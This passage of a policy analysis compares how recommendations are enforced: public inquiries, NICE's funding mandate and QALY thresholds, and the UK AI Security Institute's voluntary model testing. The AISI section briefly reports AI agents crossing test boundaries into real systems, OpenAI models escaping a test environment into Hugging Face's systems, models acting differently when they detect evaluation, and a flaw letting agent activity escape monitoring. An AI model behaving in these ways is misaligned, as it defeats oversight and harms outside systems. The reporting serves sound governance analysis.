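That committee, the Statutory Inquiries Committee, published its report in September 2024, including evidence that earlier advice might have prevented later disasters. UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) summarises witnesses as saying that the Grenfell Tower fire might never have happened if the authorities had made the changes recommended in 2013 by the inquest into an earlier fire at Lakanal House. The report itself, as quoted by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2024), says more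 cautiously that the Grenfell fire "may have been less likely". It makes a similar claim about Mid Staffordshire and a 2001 inquiry into deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which it attributes to a firm of solicitors. These are informed opinions, which the committee did not test by tracing particular recommendations to particular deaths.

The committee considered several ways to follow up recommendations. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Public Inquiries* (2025), one of its members said that inquiry chairs could monitor progress themselves, but many would be unavailable or unwilling. Victims could do it, but only informally, and others might question their objectivity. The same speaker thought the system worked well in Australia, where independent monitors report to Parliament. Some British chairs have tried to stay involved. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations*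 records that Alexis Jay, who led the inquiry into child sexual abuse, was disappointed that she could not set up a monitoring group with the Home Office. The committee settled on a permanent committee of both Houses, which would question ministers and publish the status of every accepted recommendation online.

In its February 2025 reply, the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), the government conceded that there had too often been too little accountability for recommendations that earlier governments had accepted. It promised to publish guidance and consider wider reform, but would not commit to legislation. Lord Norton, who chaired the committee, welcomed the response the next day but warned that "the devil lies in the details of implementation", according to UK Parliament's *government response to house of lords statutory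 inquiries committee report* (2025). The transcript in the House of Commons' *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry* (2026) records him giving evidence in June 2026 to a Commons committee that was just starting work on Parliament's role in following up inquiries.

The British record is harder to interpret than the American one because ministers don't have to give reasons. With PTC, anyone can read FRA's argument and decide whether it was sound. When British ministers don't act on a recommendation, an outsider often can't tell whether they rejected it, ran out of money or forgot about it. For this reason, a duty to respond is worth having even where it changes no decisions.

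### Five causes of stalling

Some recommendations don't require anyone in particular to act. The Lords committee wanted Parliament to scrutinise ministers who refuse to hold an inquiry. The government marked that recommendation "accept" but added that it was a matter for Parliament, so its acceptance committed no minister to anything. The remedy is for a recommendation to name an office with the power to carry it out.

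Even when a recommendation is addressed to someone, it may have no deadline, or one that isn't enforced. Parliament's summary of the Lords report gave the government two months to respond, but the response took almost five and no penalty followed. FRA's voluntary programme for PTC had no completion date. A deadline can also fail because it is impossible to meet, as the 2015 deadline was, and an earlier date would not have helped.

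An organisation may agree with a recommendation but lack the money to carry it out. Railways had working prototypes of positive train control (PTC) by the 2000s, but they could not raise the capital to install it widely while also covering their ordinary running costs. Amtrak warned that the expense might force it to abandon routes in states from Maine to California. A legal duty without funding shifts the shortage to other parts of the budget, for instance from signalling to track repairs.

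When the addressee disagrees with a recommendation on its merits, a different treatment is needed, because more pressure may produce a worse decision. FRA thought a national requirement was poor value. The British government refused to let an inquiry's chair veto changes to the inquiry's terms of reference, saying ministers might need to act if circumstances changed. In both cases the useful next step is for a third party to judge the reasons. Congress overruled FRA, but GAO did not independently check the figures until five years after the Act.

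Attention to a recommendation also fades, even when everyone agrees with it and it would cost very little. In 2014 an earlier Lords committee recommended that ministers announce an inquiry and its chair separately. Ministers already did this, and the government promised to put it into law. Ten years later the new committee had to repeat the recommendation, and the government listed the change as "under consideration".

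## NICE: assessments that oblige the English health service to pay

When the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends a medicine, the National Health Service (NHS) in England must by law pay for it, normally within three months. The US railway regulator could decline advice on positive train control by giving its reasons, but the NHS cannot decline a NICE recommendation this way. NICE dates from 1999. Its chief executive, Jonathan Benger, says in Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) that it "set out to end the postcode lottery in access to medicines". Under this lottery, patients in one district could get a drug that patients in the next could not.

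The duty to pay applies only to NICE's technology appraisals, each of which covers a particular treatment or a group of similar products. The NHS doesn't have to fund what NICE recommends in its clinical guidelines, which cover how to care for people with a given condition, or in its separate guidance on medical devices and software.

### From referral to payment

*The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013), a set of regulations, allows NICE to make a technology appraisal recommendation only about a technology that the Health Secretary has named in a direction. NICE then gathers evidence on how well the treatment works and what it costs. Patient experts are among those who give evidence, according to a NICE process guide (2018). An independent committee weighs the evidence and decides whether to recommend the treatment.

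Anyone can contest the result before an appeal panel or in court. In a 2018 consultation, the UK government proposed letting NICE recruit health workers for these panels from the whole UK rather than only from England. People can also go to court over the choice of procedure. In 2019 NICE decided that Kuvan, a drug for the inherited disorder PKU, failed three of the seven criteria for its programme on very rare diseases and would have to go through a standard appraisal. That programme allows prices up to ten times higher, so the decision greatly reduced the drug's chances. An 11-year-old girl with PKU asked the High Court to overturn the decision, arguing that Kuvan met all seven criteria. The judge dismissed her claim, and she went on to the Court of Appeal.

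If the committee recommends the treatment, the bodies that hold the money must pay for it within 90 days. NICE's appraisals list these bodies as NHS England, the integrated care boards that plan and buy care locally, and local authorities in their public health work. NICE can set a longer period if the NHS must first train staff or install equipment, or if the product isn't yet on sale in England. In Wales, the NHS must usually provide the money within two months of the final draft.

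The duty leaves doctors free to decide what to prescribe. NICE recommends most treatments "as an option", and explains the phrase with the drug trastuzumab. If a patient has advanced breast cancer and her doctor thinks trastuzumab is the right treatment, the NHS must make it available. According to the trade journal HSJ, a funding mandate gives patients a legal right to a treatment, which they can enforce by taking the local NHS body to court.

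The health service has no duty to pay for a treatment until NICE publishes a recommendation, so a late appraisal means lost sales for the manufacturer. By contrast, the House bill of November 2026 on frontier AI would let a developer go ahead if the government were late. Rejections are also hard to reverse. NICE does not routinely reconsider them, though a company can ask for a new appraisal if it has significant new evidence.

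### The quality-adjusted life year

NICE uses a common unit of benefit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), to compare treatments for different conditions, such as cancer and arthritis. The QALY combines the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state of health with a weight of 0.7 counts as 0.7 QALYs. The weights depend on how members of the public judge different states of health. The weights in use are based on data from the 1990s, and NICE (2025) planned to replace them with weights from a survey of 1,200 people.

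Suppose a new medicine costs £18,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and raises patients' quality of life from 0.5 to 0.7 for three years. If we ignore the discount that NICE applies to later years, each patient gains 0.2 QALYs a year, or 0.6 in total. Dividing £18,000 by 0.6 gives £30,000 per QALY gained, which economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio.

NICE compares the ratio with a threshold range, which for over two decades was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine below £20,000 normally counted as good value and one above £30,000 did not. In between, the committee also considered factors such as how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was. Since the start of April 2026, the range has been £25,000 to £35,000. The table applies both ranges to a medicine that adds 0.6 QALYs,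 at four prices.

| Extra cost per patient | Cost per QALY | Old range | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| £14,400 | £24,000 | Inside | Below |
| £18,000 | £30,000 | At the top | In the middle |
| £20,400 | £34,000 | Above | Inside |
| £24,000 | £40,000 | Above | Above |

At £18,000, the medicine was on the edge of rejection under the old range, and a committee with doubts about the trial data could easily have refused it. Under the new range, it is £3,000 below the ceiling. Its manufacturer could raise the extra cost by that amount, to £21,000, with no added benefit to patients.

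Committees do not treat the ceiling as absolute. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers* cites an empirical estimate that, under the old range, a committee became more likely to reject a treatment than accept it only when the treatment cost more than about £40,000 per QALY. NICE could also accept up to about £50,000 per QALY for some life-extending treatments given at the end of life.

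NICE recommends 91 per cent of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year. Its threshold affects prices before a committee meets, because a company that expects to fail can offer the NHS a discount, so the high approval rate does not mean that NICE is lenient. The rate alone is as poor a guide to NICE as the share of implemented recommendations is to GAO.

### What a duty to pay changes

The NHS must fund treatments that NICE recommends in its appraisals, but it may ignore recommendations in NICE's guidelines. If this legal duty matters, treatments should spread faster after an appraisal than after a guideline. But marketing could produce the same difference, because appraisals mostly cover new branded medicines, which manufacturers promote heavily, while a guideline may recommend an old drug that nobody has a reason to advertise.

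Research has not cleanly separated these influences. *Does the use of health technology assessment have an impact* examined 11 medicines in England and Spain, using a statistical model to relate each drug's use to how long a recommendation had been in place. It concluded that official guidance was clearly not the only influence and that its effect differed from drug to drug. The cancer drug bendamustine offered little contrast between having guidance and not having it, because NICE's recommendation was in force for the whole study period and a Spanish one for 92 per cent of it. Comparing drugs with and without guidance also does not show what difference a duty to pay makes.

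Even basic facts about uptake are scarce. *Evidence into practice*, a national study, set out to measure how many women in England with invasive breast cancer received the drugs NICE had recommended. It notes that NICE had recommended several treatments for the disease over two decades, but that information on their use among eligible patients was limited.

*Price versus clinical guidelines in primary care statin prescribing* looks at family doctors' use of cholesterol-lowering drugs, where NICE's guidance is advisory. NICE sometimes changes its advice when a patent expires and cheap copies appear, but doctors may keep to their habits or not know what a drug costs. As a result, the use of NICE's preferred medicines can vary a great deal between practices. A duty to pay would do little about this, because the recommended drug is often the cheaper one. The funding mandate helps when the body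 receiving a recommendation lacks the money to act on it, which was one cause of the delay to train control, but it doesn't change doctors' habits.

The NHS has also found ways to delay meeting very expensive duties. New hepatitis C drugs were good value per patient, but so many people had the disease that treating them all at once would have cost a great deal. NHS England limited how many patients could start treatment each month and put those in greatest need first. The Hepatitis C Trust, a charity, challenged the limit in court and lost. According to HSJ, the judge thought that if giving priority to need was legitimate, a monthly limit was a rational way to carry out the duty, "whether it was a means foreseen by NICE or not".

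NICE and NHS England later wrote a similar exception into the procedure. *Approaches to manage ‘affordability’ of high budget impact medicines* describes a test for treatments likely to cost the NHS more than £20 million a year. The company can first negotiate a lower price in confidence. If that fails, NHS England can ask NICE for extra time, usually no more than three years, to introduce the treatment in stages. NICE's current manual still has a section on varying the funding requirement because of a treatment's effect on the budget. The 2015 deadline for train control had no such exception.

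### Care that the NHS gives up

When NICE recommends a new medicine, the NHS has to pay for it out of its existing budget, so it provides less of something else. *Estimating the shares* takes £15,000 as a reasonable estimate of what the NHS spends elsewhere to produce one QALY. On that figure, the £18,000 that bought 0.6 QALYs in the example would have bought 1.2 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS. The patient who gets the medicine gains 0.6 QALYs and other patients lose 1.2, a net loss of 0.6.

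The patients who lose out when the NHS funds a new cancer drug are hard to identify. They may wait longer for an operation, or attend a clinic with one nurse fewer, and nobody will tell them that the drug was the reason. The patients who would gain know what they would lose if NICE refused, and a charity and a manufacturer speak for them. A legal duty to fund the drug strengthens their claim, because other services lack that protection and are the obvious place for the NHS to save money.

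The loss may be temporary, because a medicine's price usually falls sharply once its patent expires and the NHS can go on using it. *Estimating the shares* works through an example of a drug before and after its patent expires. Even if other care produces a QALY for every £15,000 spent, approving the drug reduced the population's health overall only if NICE had accepted a price above £50,000 per QALY. Below that, later gains from the cheap version made up for the early losses. The argument is good for a drug that doctors will still be prescribing in twenty years, but much weaker for one that a better treatment replaces before its patent expires.

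Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, objects that the higher threshold also harms prevention. Edwards, a professor of health economics at Bangor University, says the deal behind the threshold would cost the NHS around £3 billion, mostly in higher prices for branded medicines. She cites research from York University suggesting that the same sum could produce about 618,000 QALYs if the NHS spent it on prevention, roughly three times as many as treatment could. Those figures imply about £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment, close to the £15,000 above. At £30,000 per QALY, £3 billion of new medicines would produce only 100,000 QALYs. But nobody had offered to spend the £3 billion on prevention, and if the NHS had saved the money, it might well have spent it on hospital care.

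UK government ministers argue the opposite in *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes*. They say that the threshold had not moved for more than two decades and that refusals on cost alone kept useful treatments from patients. General prices have risen by much more than 25 per cent since 1999, so the old range had become steadily stricter in real terms. But inflation does not justify paying £35,000 for a QALY if the NHS can still produce one elsewhere for £15,000, so the objection about displaced care remains.

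### Ministers take control of the threshold

Drug companies gain from a higher threshold because they can charge more for the same benefit, but they are unlikely to get one by disputing individual appraisals. In 2025 the pressure for a higher threshold came through trade and investment. The United States threatened tariffs on British medicines, and New Statesman's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026) says a handful of companies had withdrawn £2 billion of investment from Britain by the end of that year. The article, by a campaigner against the deal, calls this attempted blackmail. The companies may also have had ordinary commercial reasons to invest elsewhere.

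In December 2025, Britain and the US announced an agreement under which British medicines would enter the US free of tariffs for at least three years, a trade worth at least £5 billion a year. In return, Britain would raise NICE's threshold and, over ten years, increase spending on new medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of national income. In a later written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* (2026), a health minister described the new threshold range as "in line with the commitments made" in the deal.

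NICE said it could not carry out the promise without a direction from the Health Secretary, who had no power to give one. On 9 December the government proposed regulations to create that power, with a five-week consultation.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 replies. When asked whether ministers' new power to direct NICE should be limited to the standard threshold, 57 per cent disagreed, but for different reasons. Many did not want ministers to have any such power, while others wanted it to be broader. Among businesses, 62 per cent disagreed, and the department explains that supporters of a broader power hoped it would make Britain a more attractive market. Of those who replied on whether NICE should be free to skip consultation on changes that follow from a minister's direction, 76 per cent were opposed. The government went ahead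 on both points, though it confined the power to standard appraisals and those for very rare diseases.

Its defence was that the threshold determines how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, and that an elected government should decide this. NICE takes the same view of spending in a taxpayer-funded service. The argument is partly persuasive. A committee of experts can estimate what a drug does for patients, but has no special authority on what the country should pay for it. The regulations also leave NICE in charge of its other methods, and ministers cannot use the power to order NICE to approve a particular drug.

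However, ministers chose the new figure in a trade negotiation, in exchange for lower tariffs, and they may raise the threshold again for similar reasons. Edwards expects the industry to press for increases in line with inflation. According to Edwards, Benger told the Financial Times that further rises would bring diminishing returns and that there were better ways to support the industry.

Parliament had little chance to intervene. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that ministers signed the regulations on 2 March and that they took effect on 24 March. A Lords committee complained on 17 March that the government had given too little information to make the policy clear. A joint committee of both Houses reported on 15 April, three weeks after the rules took effect, that the regulations made "unusual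 or unexpected use" of the power in the parent Act. Members of both Houses tabled motions to stop the regulations, but the motions lapsed when the session ended on 29 April.

Two campaign groups, Global Justice Now and Just Treatment, then threatened to take the government to court, according to a May report titled *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence* (Pye, 2026). In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal was good value. Their letter raised the lack of a comprehensive impact assessment (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

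Estimates of the effects vary widely. New Statesman gives a cost of £64 billion by 2036 and quotes the health economist Karl Claxton's prediction that by 2033 the extra deaths would exceed those from Covid. That prediction depends heavily on how much care each pound displaces, so the uncertainty in the £15,000 figure becomes a much larger uncertainty in the number of deaths. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate of the benefits by the industry's trade association, whose members receive the money.

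NICE expected the new range to let it approve three to five more medicines a year. Within months, the UK government's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* attributed nine approvals to the change. NICE's forecast may have been too low. The change also applied to appraisals already under way, so several borderline cases may have been approved together at the start. The government may also have counted some drugs that would have been approved anyway.

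### An AI tool for prostate cancer

Until recently the funding mandate covered very few AI products. NICE has assessed digital tools for years, mostly through its guidance on health technology. *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*, by Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues, describes an "early use" assessment for products with little evidence and a "routine use" assessment for more established ones. Neither creates a duty to pay. NICE lists this guidance as having "no associated funding requirement", so a hospital could decide not to buy an AI tool even if the guidance said it was good value.

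In February 2026 NICE announced the National HealthTech Access Programme, which puts a few devices, tests and digital tools through the same kind of appraisal as medicines. NICE says the programme has a funding mandate "akin to that for medicines". NICE's prioritisation board proposes products, and ministers decide which to refer for appraisal. The first topics were a sponge test for cancer of the gullet and AI tools that help diagnose prostate and breast cancer. Ministers also referred AI for reading chest X-rays, subject to further evidence.

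The prostate appraisal covers software that examines images of tissue samples. To diagnose prostate cancer, a histopathologist examines thin slices of tissue for abnormal cells and grades any tumour. The software marks suspicious areas and suggests a grade, so that the histopathologist can work faster and review urgent cases first. The number of trained histopathologists is falling, and according to NICE's assessment protocol, the shortage could delay diagnoses and put patients at risk.

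NICE selected the topic in October 2025 and began work in February 2026. In March it published a draft scope, which sets out what the appraisal will examine, and invited comments. One developer, AIRA Matrix, wanted NICE to take a proportionate approach to tools such as quality-control software, according to NICE's *Consultation comments on the draft remit and draft scope*. NICE replied that the appraisal would focus on diagnostic tools, and it settled the scope in April. It scheduled the committee's meeting for 18 November 2026 and publication for 21 April 2027. NICE started the breast cancer appraisal on the same day in February but gave no publication date for it.

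If the committee recommends the software and NICE allows the usual three months, the duty to pay will begin around 21 July 2027. Buyers started preparing long before that date. In a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, they invited companies to discuss AI for both cancers by 17 November 2025. The notice gives 1 July 2027 as the estimated start of a one-year contract.

QALYs gained are harder to estimate for this software than for a drug, because the software improves a patient's health only if it changes the diagnosis, the new diagnosis changes the treatment, and the treatment works. In an invented example, the software adds £10 to the cost of each patient's diagnosis, and one patient in 1,000 gains 0.3 QALYs because the software finds a tumour that the specialist would have missed. The average gain is 0.0003 QALYs, so the cost per QALY is about £33,000, which is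 inside the new range and above the old one. If the software helps only one patient in 2,000, the cost per QALY doubles to about £67,000, well above both ranges. If it instead helps one in 1,000 and also saves £4 of the specialist's time on each case, the cost per QALY falls to £20,000. The decision to make the NHS pay could therefore depend on a difference of one patient in 2,000, which only a very large trial could detect.

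Software also changes more often than medicines. A drug that NICE approves in 2027 will be the same compound in 2030, but a developer may update its AI tool several times by then, and the evidence will be about the old version. A funding mandate therefore needs an expiry rule like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Otherwise, the NHS could owe money for a version that nobody has assessed. It is also unclear whether AI tools will become cheap with age, as medicines do when their patents expire. If a developer keeps its price up through yearly contracts and regular updates, the NHS would have no later savings to make up for the care it gave up to pay for the tool at the start.

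## The UK AI Security Institute: testing frontier models by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government, but its findings are not binding, whereas a recommendation from NICE commits the health service to spending money. AISI cannot delay a release or require developers to submit models for testing. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI reports on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 ministers promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

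### How AISI gets to see a model

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Companies were slow to keep the promise. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites press reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it requested to their latest models. By 2026, government testing before release was routine. According to MLex, Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, told a standards conference that developers cooperated because they wanted to hear about problems in their software.

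AISI tests models for potentially dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. Its specialists also attack models' safeguards to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. The results go to the developer and inform the government, but the public sees only what AISI or the developer publishes. In 2024 a committee of MPs asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested, a summary of the results and whether it had requested any changes, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors in general get private access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

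AISI's arrangement lacks most of the six parts of an implementation mechanism. The developer triggers a test by offering a model. It is also the addressee, but it has no duty to reply. The only deadline is the developer's launch date, and the launch can go ahead even if AISI hasn't finished testing. The developer faces no sanction, so it has nothing to appeal.

In September 2026 AISI lost access to several models, apparently for reasons unrelated to its findings. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, though it had given the model to similar American bodies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* says this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's current director, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had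 access.

Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so either the policy allowed British testing once the Americans had finished or officials had not applied it consistently.

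The White House reversed its position in October after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph. AISI therefore depends on the goodwill of both the US government and the companies.

### What happened to the findings

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, red-team their safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that both companies then reported on the work publicly. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Developers have a reason to act on these findings, because they can fix the weaknesses AISI reports before criminals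 find them.

AISI kept finding weaknesses in 2026. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. Outsiders can learn from a card that a weakness existed, but can't easily check whether it was fixed. The developer writes the card, and AISI has good reason to keep its methods private, since a full description would help people misuse the model. The public has to trust that either the developer or AISI would disclose a serious weakness that was still unfixed at launch.

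AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, crossed the boundaries of cybersecurity tests and reached real systems. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no harm as a result. The tests involved reduced safeguards, so the count is a poor guide to how often the products customers use would do the same.

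The clearest effect of the July finding was to add urgency to a political debate about making pre-release testing compulsory. Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law.

### Influence inside government

Some of AISI's influence comes from its staff's connections elsewhere in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect the country from cyberattacks. These connections let AISI warn the prime minister's office or the security agencies without a formal procedure. Transformer concludes that AISI appears to have more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington, although neither can regulate.

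AISI officials wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the autumn of 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that after receiving the letter, Burnham promised to push for major safeguards before he hosts the summit of the G20 group of large economies in November 2027. In remarks his office released on 30 November, he said frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected" and brought huge risks. He had also acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

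The letter probably helped to change his mind, but so did a cyberattack. The work and pensions ministry disclosed that weekend that the attack had forced it to take services offline. One commentator quoted by The Week credits the attack and the letter equally. This is conceptual use of evidence in Weiss's sense, since Burnham came to see AI as a more urgent problem without acting on a particular test result. The change may not last, and The Week warns that his timetable could shift dramatically.

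AISI's reputation gives it some leverage over developers too. A company that refuses to submit a model can expect questions, as Anthropic found when de Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 went to a parliamentary committee. But the same reputation can help ministers put off legislation. In August, Narayan said the government would consider requiring tests before release if existing mechanisms did not provide adequate safeguards, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. AISI's presence helps ministers argue that those mechanisms are working.

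### Would AISI soften a finding?

AISI must ask the same few companies for access to each new model. This gives it a reason to word a finding gently, or to agree not to publish it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders with only public information often can't tell whether someone has softened or withheld a negative result.

De Zoete's reaction to losing access was mild. He told MPs that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic", and stressed its "trusted relationships". A regulator that a company had shut out would probably have used stronger words. This is evidence that AISI depends on developers, but not that it has changed a finding to please them. His account may also have been fair, since Anthropic had excluded everyone outside the United States.

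AISI's record is a fairly good reply. It documented unauthorised actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies whose cooperation it badly needs, and both companies include its findings in their own system cards. The government funds AISI, so it doesn't have the conflict of interest of a private auditor paid by the company it audits. It lost access in September, reportedly because of American policy, and a minister successfully lobbied to restore it.

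However, most of this evidence concerns flaws that a developer can fix. Developers are glad to hear about those before launch, but would be much less glad to hear that no quick repair exists and that the launch should wait for months. Delivering that finding would be the hardest test of AISI's independence, and a good record on repairable flaws doesn't show how it would behave. Publishing what the MPs asked for in 2024 would help, because the public could then see when a developer refused to make a requested change.

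A legal right of access would remove one reason to soften findings, but it would not make every test reliable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that some recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model does not solve the problem. During one phase of training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases where its written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent, according to research cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

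### The promised law

British governments have promised binding rules since AISI's early days. The previous Conservative government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out a case for future requirements on developers of highly capable models. Labour, which took office in July 2024, agreed with a committee of MPs that Britain needed a law specifically on AI. It said it would "shortly" publish proposals for binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

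The government also promised to establish AISI in statute. That would have made the institute harder to abolish, but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so it might not have gained the power to compel anyone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said the government was drafting a bill on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 the government had still not introduced one. Ministers had accepted the advice without setting a date, as they had with several recommendations from public inquiries.

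In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms appear. It described AISI as technically excellent but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

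In October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports.

Her criticism became partly out of date within days. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was near the end of its passage through the House of Lords. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions on companies that refused. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model.

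Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose more modestly, as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. It adds that further regulations and a consultation with industry would have to follow. Smith may well be right about how broad the powers are, but the bill is about cybersecurity, so it looks like a weak basis for requiring tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

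The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed proposal, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and of any power to halt their deployment. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each sets its own threshold and judges whether its own models meet it.

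The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause high-risk training and delay or ban a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

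If AISI stays separate from the regulator, engineers may talk more freely to its testers than they would to someone who can fine their employer. This advantage would shrink if the regulator acted on whatever AISI found, because developers would soon treat every conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator.

A harder problem is that most of the leading models come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, which the committee acknowledges are beyond the reach of British law. Britain can threaten to keep a model off its market, but it needs these models for its economy and its cyber defences. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. If AISI had held a legal right to Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic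 would have had to either break British law or refuse a request from the White House, and it would probably have kept the model out of Britain.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have offered outside evaluators deeper access than AISI usually gets. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a company with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee, so they can examine how it uses its models internally.

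METR, an American evaluation organisation, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a flaw that could let some of an agent's activity escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a test from outside would probably have missed it. METR published its findings with some redactions, giving the public more detail to judge than a line in a system card would.

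The second assessment followed an incident in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, instead of the planned two. OpenAI gave them fuller records when they asked, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

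In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support but have committed to little. The two assessments so far were short and narrow, and neither involved the continuous presence Amodei described.

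Charnock and colleagues set out the choices that would determine how much such a presence achieves. The table shows the range of options for three of these choices and what they recommend for each.

| Question | Weakest option | Strongest option | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do evaluators stay? | A fixed period | Continuously | Continuously |
| What do they publish? | Nothing | A detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
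| Who hears about a serious concern? | Nobody in particular | A government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive information before publication, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. To reassure nervous companies, Charnock and colleagues also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would defeat much of the purpose, because a company would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were worst.

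They also want the developer to publish a reply that lists the recommendations it will adopt and its plan for adopting them. This resembles the US Transportation Secretary's duty to answer the NTSB, but it would rest on a voluntary promise that the developer could abandon. In older American industries, companies can't send inspectors away after a bad report. The nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present.

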